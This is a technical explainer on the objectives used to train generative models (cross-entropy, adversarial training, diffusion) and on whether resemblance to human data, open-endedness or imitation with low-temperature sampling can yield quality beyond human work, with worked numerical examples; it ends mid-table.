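# What generative models are trained for, and how improvement beyond human quality could be recognised

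## What are generative models trained to do?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or other outputs after learning from examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude contain one, as do programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. In the first stage of training, developers collect a very large number of things that people have made and adjust the model until its outputs resemble them. This target defines what it means for an output to be like human work, but judging whether an output is better than human work, or whether the next version of a system is better than the present one, requires a further standard.

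### A model as a probability distribution

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution over outputs, which gives each possible text or image some probability of appearing. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on one family of these models, starts from two such distributions. The first is the data distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, which describes how often different kinds of web pages, photographs and other data occur in the world. Nobody can write it down, and developers have only a finite set of examples drawn from it. The second is the model's distribution, $p_\phi$, which is defined by a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\phi$. Training changes $\phi$ to bring $p_\phi$ close to $p_{\text{data}}$.

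To sample from a model is to draw an output at random according to its probabilities, which is why the same question can get two different answers. Most text models do this piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, describes the loop, the model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token, the program draws one of them and appends it, and the cycle starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole text $x$ is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

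$$p_\phi(x)=\prod_i p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ means all the tokens before the $i$-th.

The user or developer can adjust the probabilities used in the draw with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. The usual rule raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Temperature 1 leaves these unchanged. At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the program picks the most probable token almost every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran chess-playing models at temperatures from 0.001, where play is nearly deterministic, up to 1.5. Changing the temperature affects only how the program draws tokens and does not alter the model's learned parameters.

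Training aims to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower it, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Pretraining is the long first run of this process, over a broad collection of data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a pretrained model as having broad but unspecific capabilities. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller, chosen set of thousands to millions of labelled examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The model still learns by imitating these examples.

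### Next-token prediction

Text models mostly learn by predicting the next token. The loss is

$$L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

For each text in the data, the formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then flips the sign. It then averages the results over all texts. This quantity, which statisticians call the cross-entropy, is small when the model gave high probability to what people actually wrote.

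The link to imitation comes from an identity that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* derives in a few lines:

$$L(\phi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\phi)+H(p_{\text{data}}).$$

The last term, the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable human text is in itself, and no choice of parameters changes it. The other term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one distribution is from another:

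$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\phi)=\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\phi(x)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So a model reaches the lowest possible loss only when its texts are distributed exactly like the data.

Suppose that nine in ten texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and one in ten with "Sydney". A model that predicts those proportions has an average loss of 0.325 on this token (using natural logarithms). A second model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth about Australia, but its loss is higher, at 0.470, because the training objective rewards matching how often people write each answer, including the wrong one.

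The KL divergence also treats the two distributions differently. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that people write, so training pushes the model to give some probability to everything in the data, including mistakes. When many people contributed to the data, the target is a mixture of their distributions. Zhang and colleagues study an idealised case in which $k$ experts each label the data equally often. The model that minimises the cross-entropy then gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it.

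Some plausible losses do not have their minimum at the data distribution. One example is scheduled sampling, a method that contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. It sometimes replaces a real token in the training text with one the model has generated, to train the model to continue from its own mistakes. For sequences of two symbols, Huszár showed that as the replacements become more frequent, the minimum of the loss moves to a model that treats the second symbol as independent of the first. Even with unlimited data, such training would not recover how people write. He therefore requires any measure of fit to be lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data. Cross-entropy meets this requirement, as do the next two objectives.

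### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, replaced the prediction of tokens with a contest between two networks. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output, such as an image. A discriminator $D$ receives an image and returns a probability that it came from the real data. Their analogy is a team of counterfeiters against the police. The objective is

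$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability of being real. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it.

The argument about the optimum has two parts. Hold the generator fixed, and write $p_g$ for the distribution of its outputs. The best possible discriminator then returns

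$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

so an image three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets a score of 3/4. Put this discriminator back into the objective, and what remains for the generator to minimise is

$$-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the midpoint between them. Like KL, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. At the optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator returns 1/2 for every image, which is no better than chance. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator is always optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that, in practice, a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator can collapse, turning many noise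 inputs into the same output.

Adversarial training worked well for images but never became common for text. In *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) give the familiar reason that words are discrete, so the discriminator's output does not translate smoothly into small corrections to the generator. Their deeper reason is a proof that, for a broad class of models, making outputs harder to distinguish from real data is an indirect way of raising the likelihood of that data. For example, if a crude model chooses each word independently, a discriminator might detect that "the" is more common in real text than in the model's output, and the developers would then raise the probability of "the". Doing this for every word would give the model the word frequencies of the data, which the developers could have found by counting. Since a text model's likelihood is easy to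 compute, it is simpler to train on it directly.

### Diffusion

Most recent image generators rest on a third objective, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, put into a simple form. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, so that $x_1$ is almost the original and $x_{1000}$ almost pure noise. The network sees $x_t$ and $t$ and returns a guess $\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)$ at the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

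$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\|^2\,\big].$$

The model predicts all the noise added so far, not just the noise from the last step (*Generative Models*, 2026). To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until an image is left.

A network trained to guess noise can produce images distributed like the data because the best guess depends on that distribution. Many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same noisy picture, so no network can recover the exact noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the squared error is lowest when the network returns the average noise, given the noisy picture. That average depends on which clean images are common and which are rare. Multiplied by a known negative number, it equals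 the score, the direction in which the noisy picture's probability increases fastest.

Reversing the noising process requires only the score. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) relies on Anderson's 1982 result that, given the true score, an explicit process runs the noising backwards, passes through the same distribution at every noise level, and ends at $p_{\text{data}}$. *Diffusion-Based Representation Learning* (2021) sets out that, in the equivalent form that trains a network on scores, the denoising loss equals the squared distance to the true score plus a term that does not depend on the model. This term is the counterpart of the constant in the cross-entropy identity. A perfect diffusion model therefore has a loss above zero, as a perfect text model does, because some of the noise cannot be predicted.

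Diffusion is now used for text as well as pictures and sound. *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is one of a growing number of papers on diffusion models for text.

### Where practice departs from the ideal

All three results assume a network flexible enough to represent the data distribution. With a less flexible network, the objectives can favour different models. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modelling the ages of everyone alive with a uniform distribution from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower value would give that person zero probability. The resulting model puts about 17% of humanity above the age of 100. A discriminator would easily tell its samples from real ages, so an adversarial objective would lead to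 a lower maximum.

The results also assume access to $p_{\text{data}}$ itself, but developers have only a sample from it. On a finite training set, a model that reached the minimum loss would reproduce the training examples and nothing else. To find out why this rarely happens, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted an output as a copy when its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of about four million parameters, output quality levelled off after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it started later with larger sets. With a large enough set, the model therefore produces good new faces for a while before it starts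 copying. Training aims to match the source of the examples, and a useful model gets near that source partly because training stops before the loss on the examples reaches its minimum.

### Rewards, proxies, verifiers and successors

Today's assistants are trained further on rewards. A reward is a number rating how good an output is, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The qualities developers want, such as helpfulness, are usually hard to measure, so the reward comes from a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A common proxy is the score from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's rankings of outputs. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a program that checks proofs line by line, a suite of tests for code, or another model acting as judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model series, shows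 how the stages combine. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, trained each one further with reward models, and then returned to imitation, training a single model to match the specialists instead of people.

A current system can also help make the next one by writing its training code, supplying its examples or grading its answers. A successor is the next version of a system, produced wholly or partly by the current version. Whether a successor is an improvement is a separate question from how closely it resembles its predecessor or the human data.

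### Four meanings of "human quality"

A claim that a model has matched or passed human quality can refer to any of four standards. Proofs of Pythagoras's theorem show the differences well, because people have published hundreds of them. Suppose a correct proof is better than a faulty one and, among correct proofs, a shorter one that needs less background is better.

The lowest standard is the typical person, who may remember the formula from school but probably could not prove it. A model passes this standard just by imitating the mathematical literature, because the people who write proofs are better at mathematics than the typical person.

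The next standard is the best individual, meaning the mathematician whose proofs are best on average over many attempts, including the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues use this standard when they compare a model's average reward with the highest average among the experts who produced its data.

The best existing example is a single proof, and its author may have been a schoolteacher who had one lucky idea and whose other work was ordinary. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the best mathematician's proofs average 80 points and the best proof in print scores 95. A system whose proofs average 85 is then better on average than any individual mathematician, but if none of its proofs scores above 95, it has not produced a better proof than the best one in print.

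The highest standard is the best proof that people could produce with unlimited time and help. After centuries of attempts, the best published proof of an old theorem such as Pythagoras's may be close to that standard, but the proof of a theorem first proved last year could be far from it, since first proofs are often long and clumsy. Nobody knows how good the best possible human proof would be, and a training set can contain one only if people have already written it.

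## Does resemblance to the best training data define improvement?

Training already moves a model towards human work. One tempting definition of improvement therefore only changes the target: pick out the best human work, and call a model better the more closely its outputs resemble it. The argument for this definition runs as follows:

1. People can tell good work from bad.
2. Developers can therefore collect the best work and train a model on that alone.
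3. Training lowers the loss, and a lower loss means that the model's distribution lies closer to the distribution of the best work.
4. The closer a model's outputs are to the best work, the better they are.

Closer resemblance to the best training data does not guarantee higher quality, even in a toy case with a perfect network. Mathematically, a lower loss means a closer match to the data, within the limits of finite data and imperfect networks. If closeness defined quality, a falling loss would therefore measure improvement, and a model that matched the best work exactly could not improve further.

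### A training set of 100 proofs

Suppose a training set holds 100 different proofs of one theorem. Judges give 99 of them a mark of 5 out of 10 and one a 9. They would give a 10 to a proof that nobody has written yet. Each proof in the set occurs once, so it has a probability of 1/100 under the data distribution, while the unwritten proof has a probability of zero.

A model that reproduces this distribution exactly has a divergence of zero, and its outputs average

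$$\frac{99\times 5+9}{100}=5.04.$$

A model that always gives the best proof averages 9. Its KL divergence, measured from the model to the data, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})=1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{1/100}=\ln 100\approx 4.6\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. In the direction that next-token training uses, from the data to the model, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to 99 proofs in the data. Even a softened version, which gives the best proof 99% of the time and shares the last 1% among the others, has a loss 4.5 nats above the minimum while its outputs average 8.96.

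| What the model does | Average mark | KL, model to data | KL, data to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | 5.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives one particular 5 | 5 | 4.6 | infinite |
| Always gives the 9 | 9 | 4.6 | infinite |
| Always gives the unwritten 10 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| Always gives gibberish worth 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The formula for the divergences uses only probabilities, not the judges' marks. A model that always gives a mediocre proof has the same divergences as one that always gives the best proof. Similarly, a model that always gives a proof better than anything in print has the same divergences as one that always gives a page of gibberish.

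Training loss can fail to reflect quality even when it is finite and the model's output varies. Suppose a model copies the data half the time and gives the unwritten 10 the other half. Its average mark is 7.52, and its training loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, above the minimum. Replacing the 10 with gibberish lowers the average to 2.52 but leaves the loss unchanged.

If developers follow the argument's advice and keep only the best example as the target, a perfect imitator gives the 9 every time. That is a large gain on 5.04, and all of it comes from the decision to discard the other 99 proofs. The 10 still counts as an error. A model that gives the 9 and the 10 equally often averages 9.5, yet its loss is 0.69 nats worse than the pure imitator's. Developers could add the 10 to the data if somebody found it and recognised its quality, but the loss would not help them recognise it.

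The example shows a limit on what the objective favours, not on what a model can produce. Real networks assign some probability to outputs that nobody has written, and one of those may be better than everything in the data. Low-temperature sampling can also help a model outperform its sources, though it would change nothing in this example because all 100 proofs are equally probable.

### How developers choose the best data

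Selection accounted for the whole rise from 5.04 to 9, so the method of selection matters. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) treated this threshold as a rough sign that other readers had found the page interesting, educational or merely funny, so a page could qualify on any one of these qualities.

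Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) later labelled individual pages for quality. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, they had a language model grade several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on those grades, ran it over a collection of about 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages with a grade of 3 or more, which left about 1.3 trillion tokens. Their grading instructions focused on school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages would not dominate. This is sensible for a general training set, but a brilliant research paper could score below a clear lesson on fractions.

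For fine-tuning, developers commission answers from people or pick the best of a model's own answers, using written guidelines for what counts as good. In every case, somebody has decided what "best" means before training starts, and the answers kept under that definition become the target of the imitation objective.

Selection can also run as an automatic loop. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, describe one in which a model generates candidates, a separate verifier accepts or rejects them, and the model trains again on what the verifier accepted. In their simplified model of retraining, the probability of an output $x$ in the next round is proportional to

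$$Q_t(x)^{\rho}\,B(x)^{1-\rho}\,e^{\gamma s_t(x)}.$$

Here $Q_t$ is the current model, $B$ is a fixed base distribution such as the original pretrained model, $s_t(x)$ is the score that $x$ gets from the accepted material, and $\rho$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each influence. Because the terms multiply, an output with zero probability stays at zero however high its score. If the pretrained model could not produce the unwritten proof at all, no number of rounds would reach it. Avestimehr and colleagues write that a model could reach such outputs by mutating existing ones, combining them in new ways, exploring more broadly or getting help from people.

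The standard used to select the best data may be out of date. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, point to concepts such as entropy and the gene, whose worth became clear only through the theories and experiments they later made possible. They call the difficulty of judging such ideas in advance the verifier gap. They argue that next-token prediction does not close this gap, because training favours an abstraction only as far as it improves prediction on the training distribution. A filter built on the judgements of 1850 could have discarded the first papers on entropy, and a model trained on what remained would still have matched the data the filter rated best.

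### Likelihood and the quality of samples

Another weakness of resemblance is that different measures of it disagree. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that a model can have an excellent likelihood and terrible samples, or the reverse.

For the first case, take a good image model $p$ and a source of pure noise $q$, and build a model that draws from $p$ only 1% of the time. Nearly everything it produces is noise. Yet for any image $x$,

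$$\log\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big)\;\geq\;\log p(x)-\log 100,$$

so the log-likelihood drops by at most 4.6 nats. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a developer improved the prediction of each number by a hundredth of a nat, the total gain would be about 31 nats, which would hide the damage several times over. For larger pictures the total grows with the number of pixels while the penalty stays at 4.6.

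In the reverse case, a model stores its training pictures and returns one at random with a little noise added. Every sample looks like a real photograph, but the model gives almost no probability to photographs it hasn't stored, so its likelihood on new pictures is very low. We therefore can't infer a model's likelihood from how its samples look, or vice versa.

Huszár concluded from this that the training objective should reflect what people will use the model for. When a network is too simple to fit the data, maximum likelihood spreads the model's probability too widely, as in the example of human ages. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, from model to data, produces a model that concentrates on the most common kinds of output and may ignore rarer ones. Huszár preferred this second direction for natural-looking samples, although it is impractical as a training loss because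 it is not well defined wherever the data have zero probability.

His case depends on assuming that a person judges a sample by how surprising it is, given what that person expects to see, and that these expectations match the natural distribution. Under those assumptions, a good sample is a plausible one. That suits image captions and machine translation, where an odd result is usually wrong, but the unwritten proof would be infinitely surprising and therefore as bad as possible.

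### Image metrics and human judges

Most modern image models do not give an easily computed likelihood, so researchers have relied on other measures of resemblance. The most common has been the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. To compute it, a researcher runs about 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and records the 2,048 numbers that the network computes for each image. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers summarise each set, and the distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

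$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

It is zero when the two summaries agree.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared FID and 16 other metrics with human judgement. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models trained on four datasets: small pictures of objects, a broad collection of photographs, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images, some from a model and some from its training data, were real or fake. From the 207,000 responses, the researchers calculated each model's human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly, which was higher when the model's images were more convincing.

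Except on the dataset of small pictures, no common metric correlated strongly with the human results when computed with Inception-V3. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with other types on faces, yet adversarially trained models often had better FID. The researchers traced much of the mismatch to Inception-V3. In pictures of faces, for example, the regions that most affected FID were usually outside the face. When they replaced Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without class labels, the Fréchet distance largely agreed with people's judgements.

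They also checked whether FID was detecting a lack of variety that people cannot see in a single image, and found that it was not. One adversarial model had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although the variety of its images was further from that of the training data. In a smaller comparison, realism did increase while resemblance to the training data decreased. Strengthening a setting called guidance in one diffusion model made its images more convincing to people but less varied, and the DINOv2 distance got worse.

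Human error rate is a useful check on a resemblance metric, but it also measures resemblance, because people judged whether an image looked real rather than whether it was a good picture. An image more beautiful than any photograph in the training set would score no higher for its beauty, and might score lower if people thought it looked too beautiful to be real.

A model that copies its training set does well on such tests. If its output is exactly the training images, the distance to the training set is zero. The distance to a fresh set of real images from the same source is still very low, because both sets have nearly the same mean and covariance. Human judges would not notice the copying either, since every copy is a real photograph.

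Stein and colleagues found exact copies in the output of most models trained on the small pictures, but none of the three automatic measures of memorisation they tested reliably tracked the amount of copying. For two of the measures, they replaced the training set with test images that the models could not have copied, and the scores hardly changed, so the scores mainly reflected something other than copying. They recommended searching for copied images directly, which is slow but works. On the three larger datasets, that search found no conclusive case of pixel-by-pixel copying, so the best models' scores there did not come from such copying.

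### Open-endedness: comparing outputs with what came before

All these measures compare a model with a fixed set of examples, so none can give an output a higher score for going beyond that set. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) instead defines open-endedness by comparing each new product of a system with what an observer has learnt from the earlier ones.

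A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which could be proofs, aircraft designs or game-playing programs. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The sequence is novel for that observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, however far ahead the observer looks, some still later artifact is harder to predict from present knowledge. The sequence is learnable if

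$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system is both. Imagine a student reading the papers of a research laboratory in order. After ten papers, her prediction error might be 3 for the twentieth paper and 5 for the thirtieth. After fifteen papers, her error for the twentieth has fallen to 2. The increase from 3 to 5 is novelty, and the decrease from 3 to 2 is learnability.

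Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first displays uniform random noise. A viewer gradually learns that every pattern is equally likely. After that, no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so the sequence is no longer novel. The second also shows noise, but someone occasionally uses a remote control to switch it to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch can surprise the viewer, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

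A model that only reproduces a fixed dataset is not open-ended, for the same reason as the first television. An observer who can model the dataset eventually has nothing left to learn from the model's outputs, just as a reader who knows the 100 proofs and how often each occurs can learn nothing more from the perfect imitator. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the foundation models of 2024, large models trained on broad data, were not open-ended for such an observer. They acknowledged that the argument is weaker when a model is periodically retrained on new data or given new material in its input.

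Their leading positive example is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind trained partly by having it play itself. The artifacts are its successive policies, or rules for choosing moves. These were novel to expert players, who would rarely have chosen some of the winning moves. They were also learnable, because people who studied the program's games improved their results against it. Further training then produced policies that could beat even those people.

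### Novel and learnable is not yet better

AlphaGo's later policies were better because they won more games, but neither inequality includes winning. Suppose a program publishes a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem every day, each longer than the last by one pointless detour built from earlier detours. Proofs far in the future are hard to predict, and reading each day's proof makes the next ones easier to predict. The sequence can satisfy both inequalities even though every proof is worse than the one before.

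Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the same objection in general form: an agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without acquiring the information it needs to perform better. Their own definition ties novelty to reward. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action $A$ and receives a reward whose average depends on unknown facts $\theta$ about the environment. For each level of expected reward $\rho$ they define the bit-equivalent,

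$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\geq\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of the action and $I(\theta;A)$, the mutual information, measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. So $B_\rho$ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching reward levels whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

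Choosing among 100 proofs fails this test. Picking one option out of 100 never takes more than $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of information, however long the agent studies them. Zhu and Van Roy prove the same kind of limit for several standard bandit problems, including some with infinitely many actions. Their example of an environment that passes amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a randomly drawn but fixed amount to the reward. The amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six helps. An agent that learns about the first few switches and then steadily widens its search can keep finding useful ones forever.

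This fixes the definition, but only by assuming that the environment supplies a reward. Someone still has to decide what the reward measures, as the judges did when they marked the proofs. The definition also covers only bandit problems in which the environment never changes, a limit Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge.

Cao and Yang offer a test that relies less on a reward. It compares the total length of the shortest solutions that a limited search can find for a family of problems, with and without a new concept. The concept is worth having if it reduces the total by more than the length of its own definition and if it lets the search solve some problems it could not solve before. A lemma that takes ten lines to prove and saves four lines in each of five later proofs meets the first condition, because it saves twenty lines in total. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026)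 likewise measures progress by a smaller, more reusable set of building blocks that yields deeper and more varied combinations. Both approaches favour economy, which is valuable in mathematics but is little help in judging whether a novel is moving or a medicine is safe. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) requires more of a system, which must observe the consequences of what it makes, revise its view of the problem and work under constraints that express values.

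### Whose surprise counts?

Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. They describe an oracle who knows the perfect strategy for Go and judges programs by how often they beat that strategy. No version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, would be novel to this oracle. For an average player, the program's style eventually becomes too strange to learn from. The same sequence of programs is open-ended for a professional but not for the oracle or the average player, although the programs win the same number of games in all three cases.

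Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long an observer watches it. The agent AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

They respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, since researchers can then measure how well that observer predicts. They also suggest that all sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree, but leave the question open. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes the same subjectivity and adopts the definition anyway, partly because the definition raises the question of whom a system's novelty might put at risk. Other researchers have applied it to their own systems. For example, *ROTATE* (2025)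 argues that its method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners meets the definition.

Another objection is that the observer must fix the loss, and therefore which features count, in advance and without knowledge of the system. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, observes that open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) goes further, agreeing with Stepney and Hickinbotham, two critics of such measures, that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure chosen beforehand. Hughes and colleagues disagree and maintain that measurement is both possible and important. The dispute is still open, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports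 no full consensus on a definition and favours studying the mechanisms that produce novelty instead.

Some definitions set a higher bar for what counts as new. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) restates a three-level scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation is change that an existing model of the system already covers, innovation requires a change to that model, and transformation requires a change to the concepts from which the model is built. Only innovation and transformation count towards open-endedness. In mathematics, a new proof by known methods might be variation, while the invention of negative numbers might be innovation or transformation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly requires an agent to change the variables and rules through which it defines its future, since many systems only adjust settings within a fixed space. These schemes grade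 how deep a change is, but a deep change can still be for the worse, as when a scientific field reorganises itself around a mistaken theory.

### Imitating discovery instead of discoveries

A defender of resemblance could answer that the examples so far were the wrong kind, since the 100 proofs are finished products. If the training set instead recorded how mathematicians improved each proof, a model whose output resembled that data would have learnt to improve proofs. It might then produce a better proof than any in the set.

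Cao and Yang propose roughly this sort of data. Their examples would show a set of problems, the point at which existing concepts fail, the new concept someone introduced and the later problems it helped to solve. They note that almost all existing training data show people using concepts that others had already invented. Hughes and colleagues do not rule out such a dataset, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom keep neat records of how ideas develop and because a system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced.

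Even an ideal history of improvements requires a standard of quality, because somebody has to decide which changes were improvements. A model trained on that history would propose changes that look like past improvements, but somebody would still have to check whether each one is an improvement.

### Resemblance as a guide below the ceiling

Resemblance is still a useful measure. For the earlier model that copies the 100 proofs half the time and produces gibberish the other half, training that removes the gibberish lowers the loss by 0.69 nats and raises the average mark from 2.52 to 5.04. Most of the early progress in text and image generation was of this kind, as text went from jumbled words to sentences and images went from blurs to faces. The DINOv2 result of Stein and colleagues also supports this. Ranking models by the distance between their images and real ones, measured with a suitable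 network, gave much the same order as human judgements, at a stage when people could still tell many generated images from real ones.

Resemblance to the data stops being a guide to improvement at a lower level of quality than the phrase "best data" suggests. If the data are mixed, a model that matches them perfectly only reaches their average quality, which is 5.04 in the example, even though they include a 9. Filtering raises that level only as far as the filter can tell good from bad. A model already above that level gets worse when it is trained to match the data. If the model that gives the unwritten 10 half the time is trained until it matches the data, its loss falls by the same 0.69 nats as before, but its average mark drops from 7.52 to 5.04.

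## Can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

Although exact imitation of mixed data gives only average quality, some models trained only on human examples outperform everyone who supplied them. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, and produced it in chess by training models on weak players' games. Whether it happens depends largely on how people's mistakes are spread through the data and how the program samples from the model.

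### Why exact imitation gives average results

Suppose $k$ experts produce the data. Expert $i$ responds to an input $x$, such as a chess position, with the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. Each answer earns a reward $r(x,y)$, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that $f$ earns over a set of test inputs. If $\hat f$ is the model trained on the experts' answers, transcendence means that

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i).$$

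Transcendence therefore means passing the best individual, not necessarily the best existing example.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this is impossible at temperature 1 if all the experts answer the same inputs equally often. The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it, so $\hat f=\frac1k\sum_i f_i$.
2. Sampling from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and taking that expert's answer. The model's reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, $R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_i R(f_i)$.
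3. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it.

If three experts average 40, 60 and 80 points, the model averages 60. It can equal the best expert only when all of them are equally good. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, so a larger dataset or a larger model would not remove this limit.

### Lowering the temperature

The result changes when the program favours the model's most probable answers. For example, three chess players might each find the right move in a certain position half the time and otherwise each make a different mistake. A model that imitates all three perfectly gives the right move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6. Sampled at temperature 1, the model is right half the time, like the players. If the program always takes the most probable move, it is right every time.

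Suppose instead that all three players make the same mistake 60% of the time and find the right move the other 40%. The most probable move is then always wrong.

| Temperature | Right moves, different mistakes | Right moves, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

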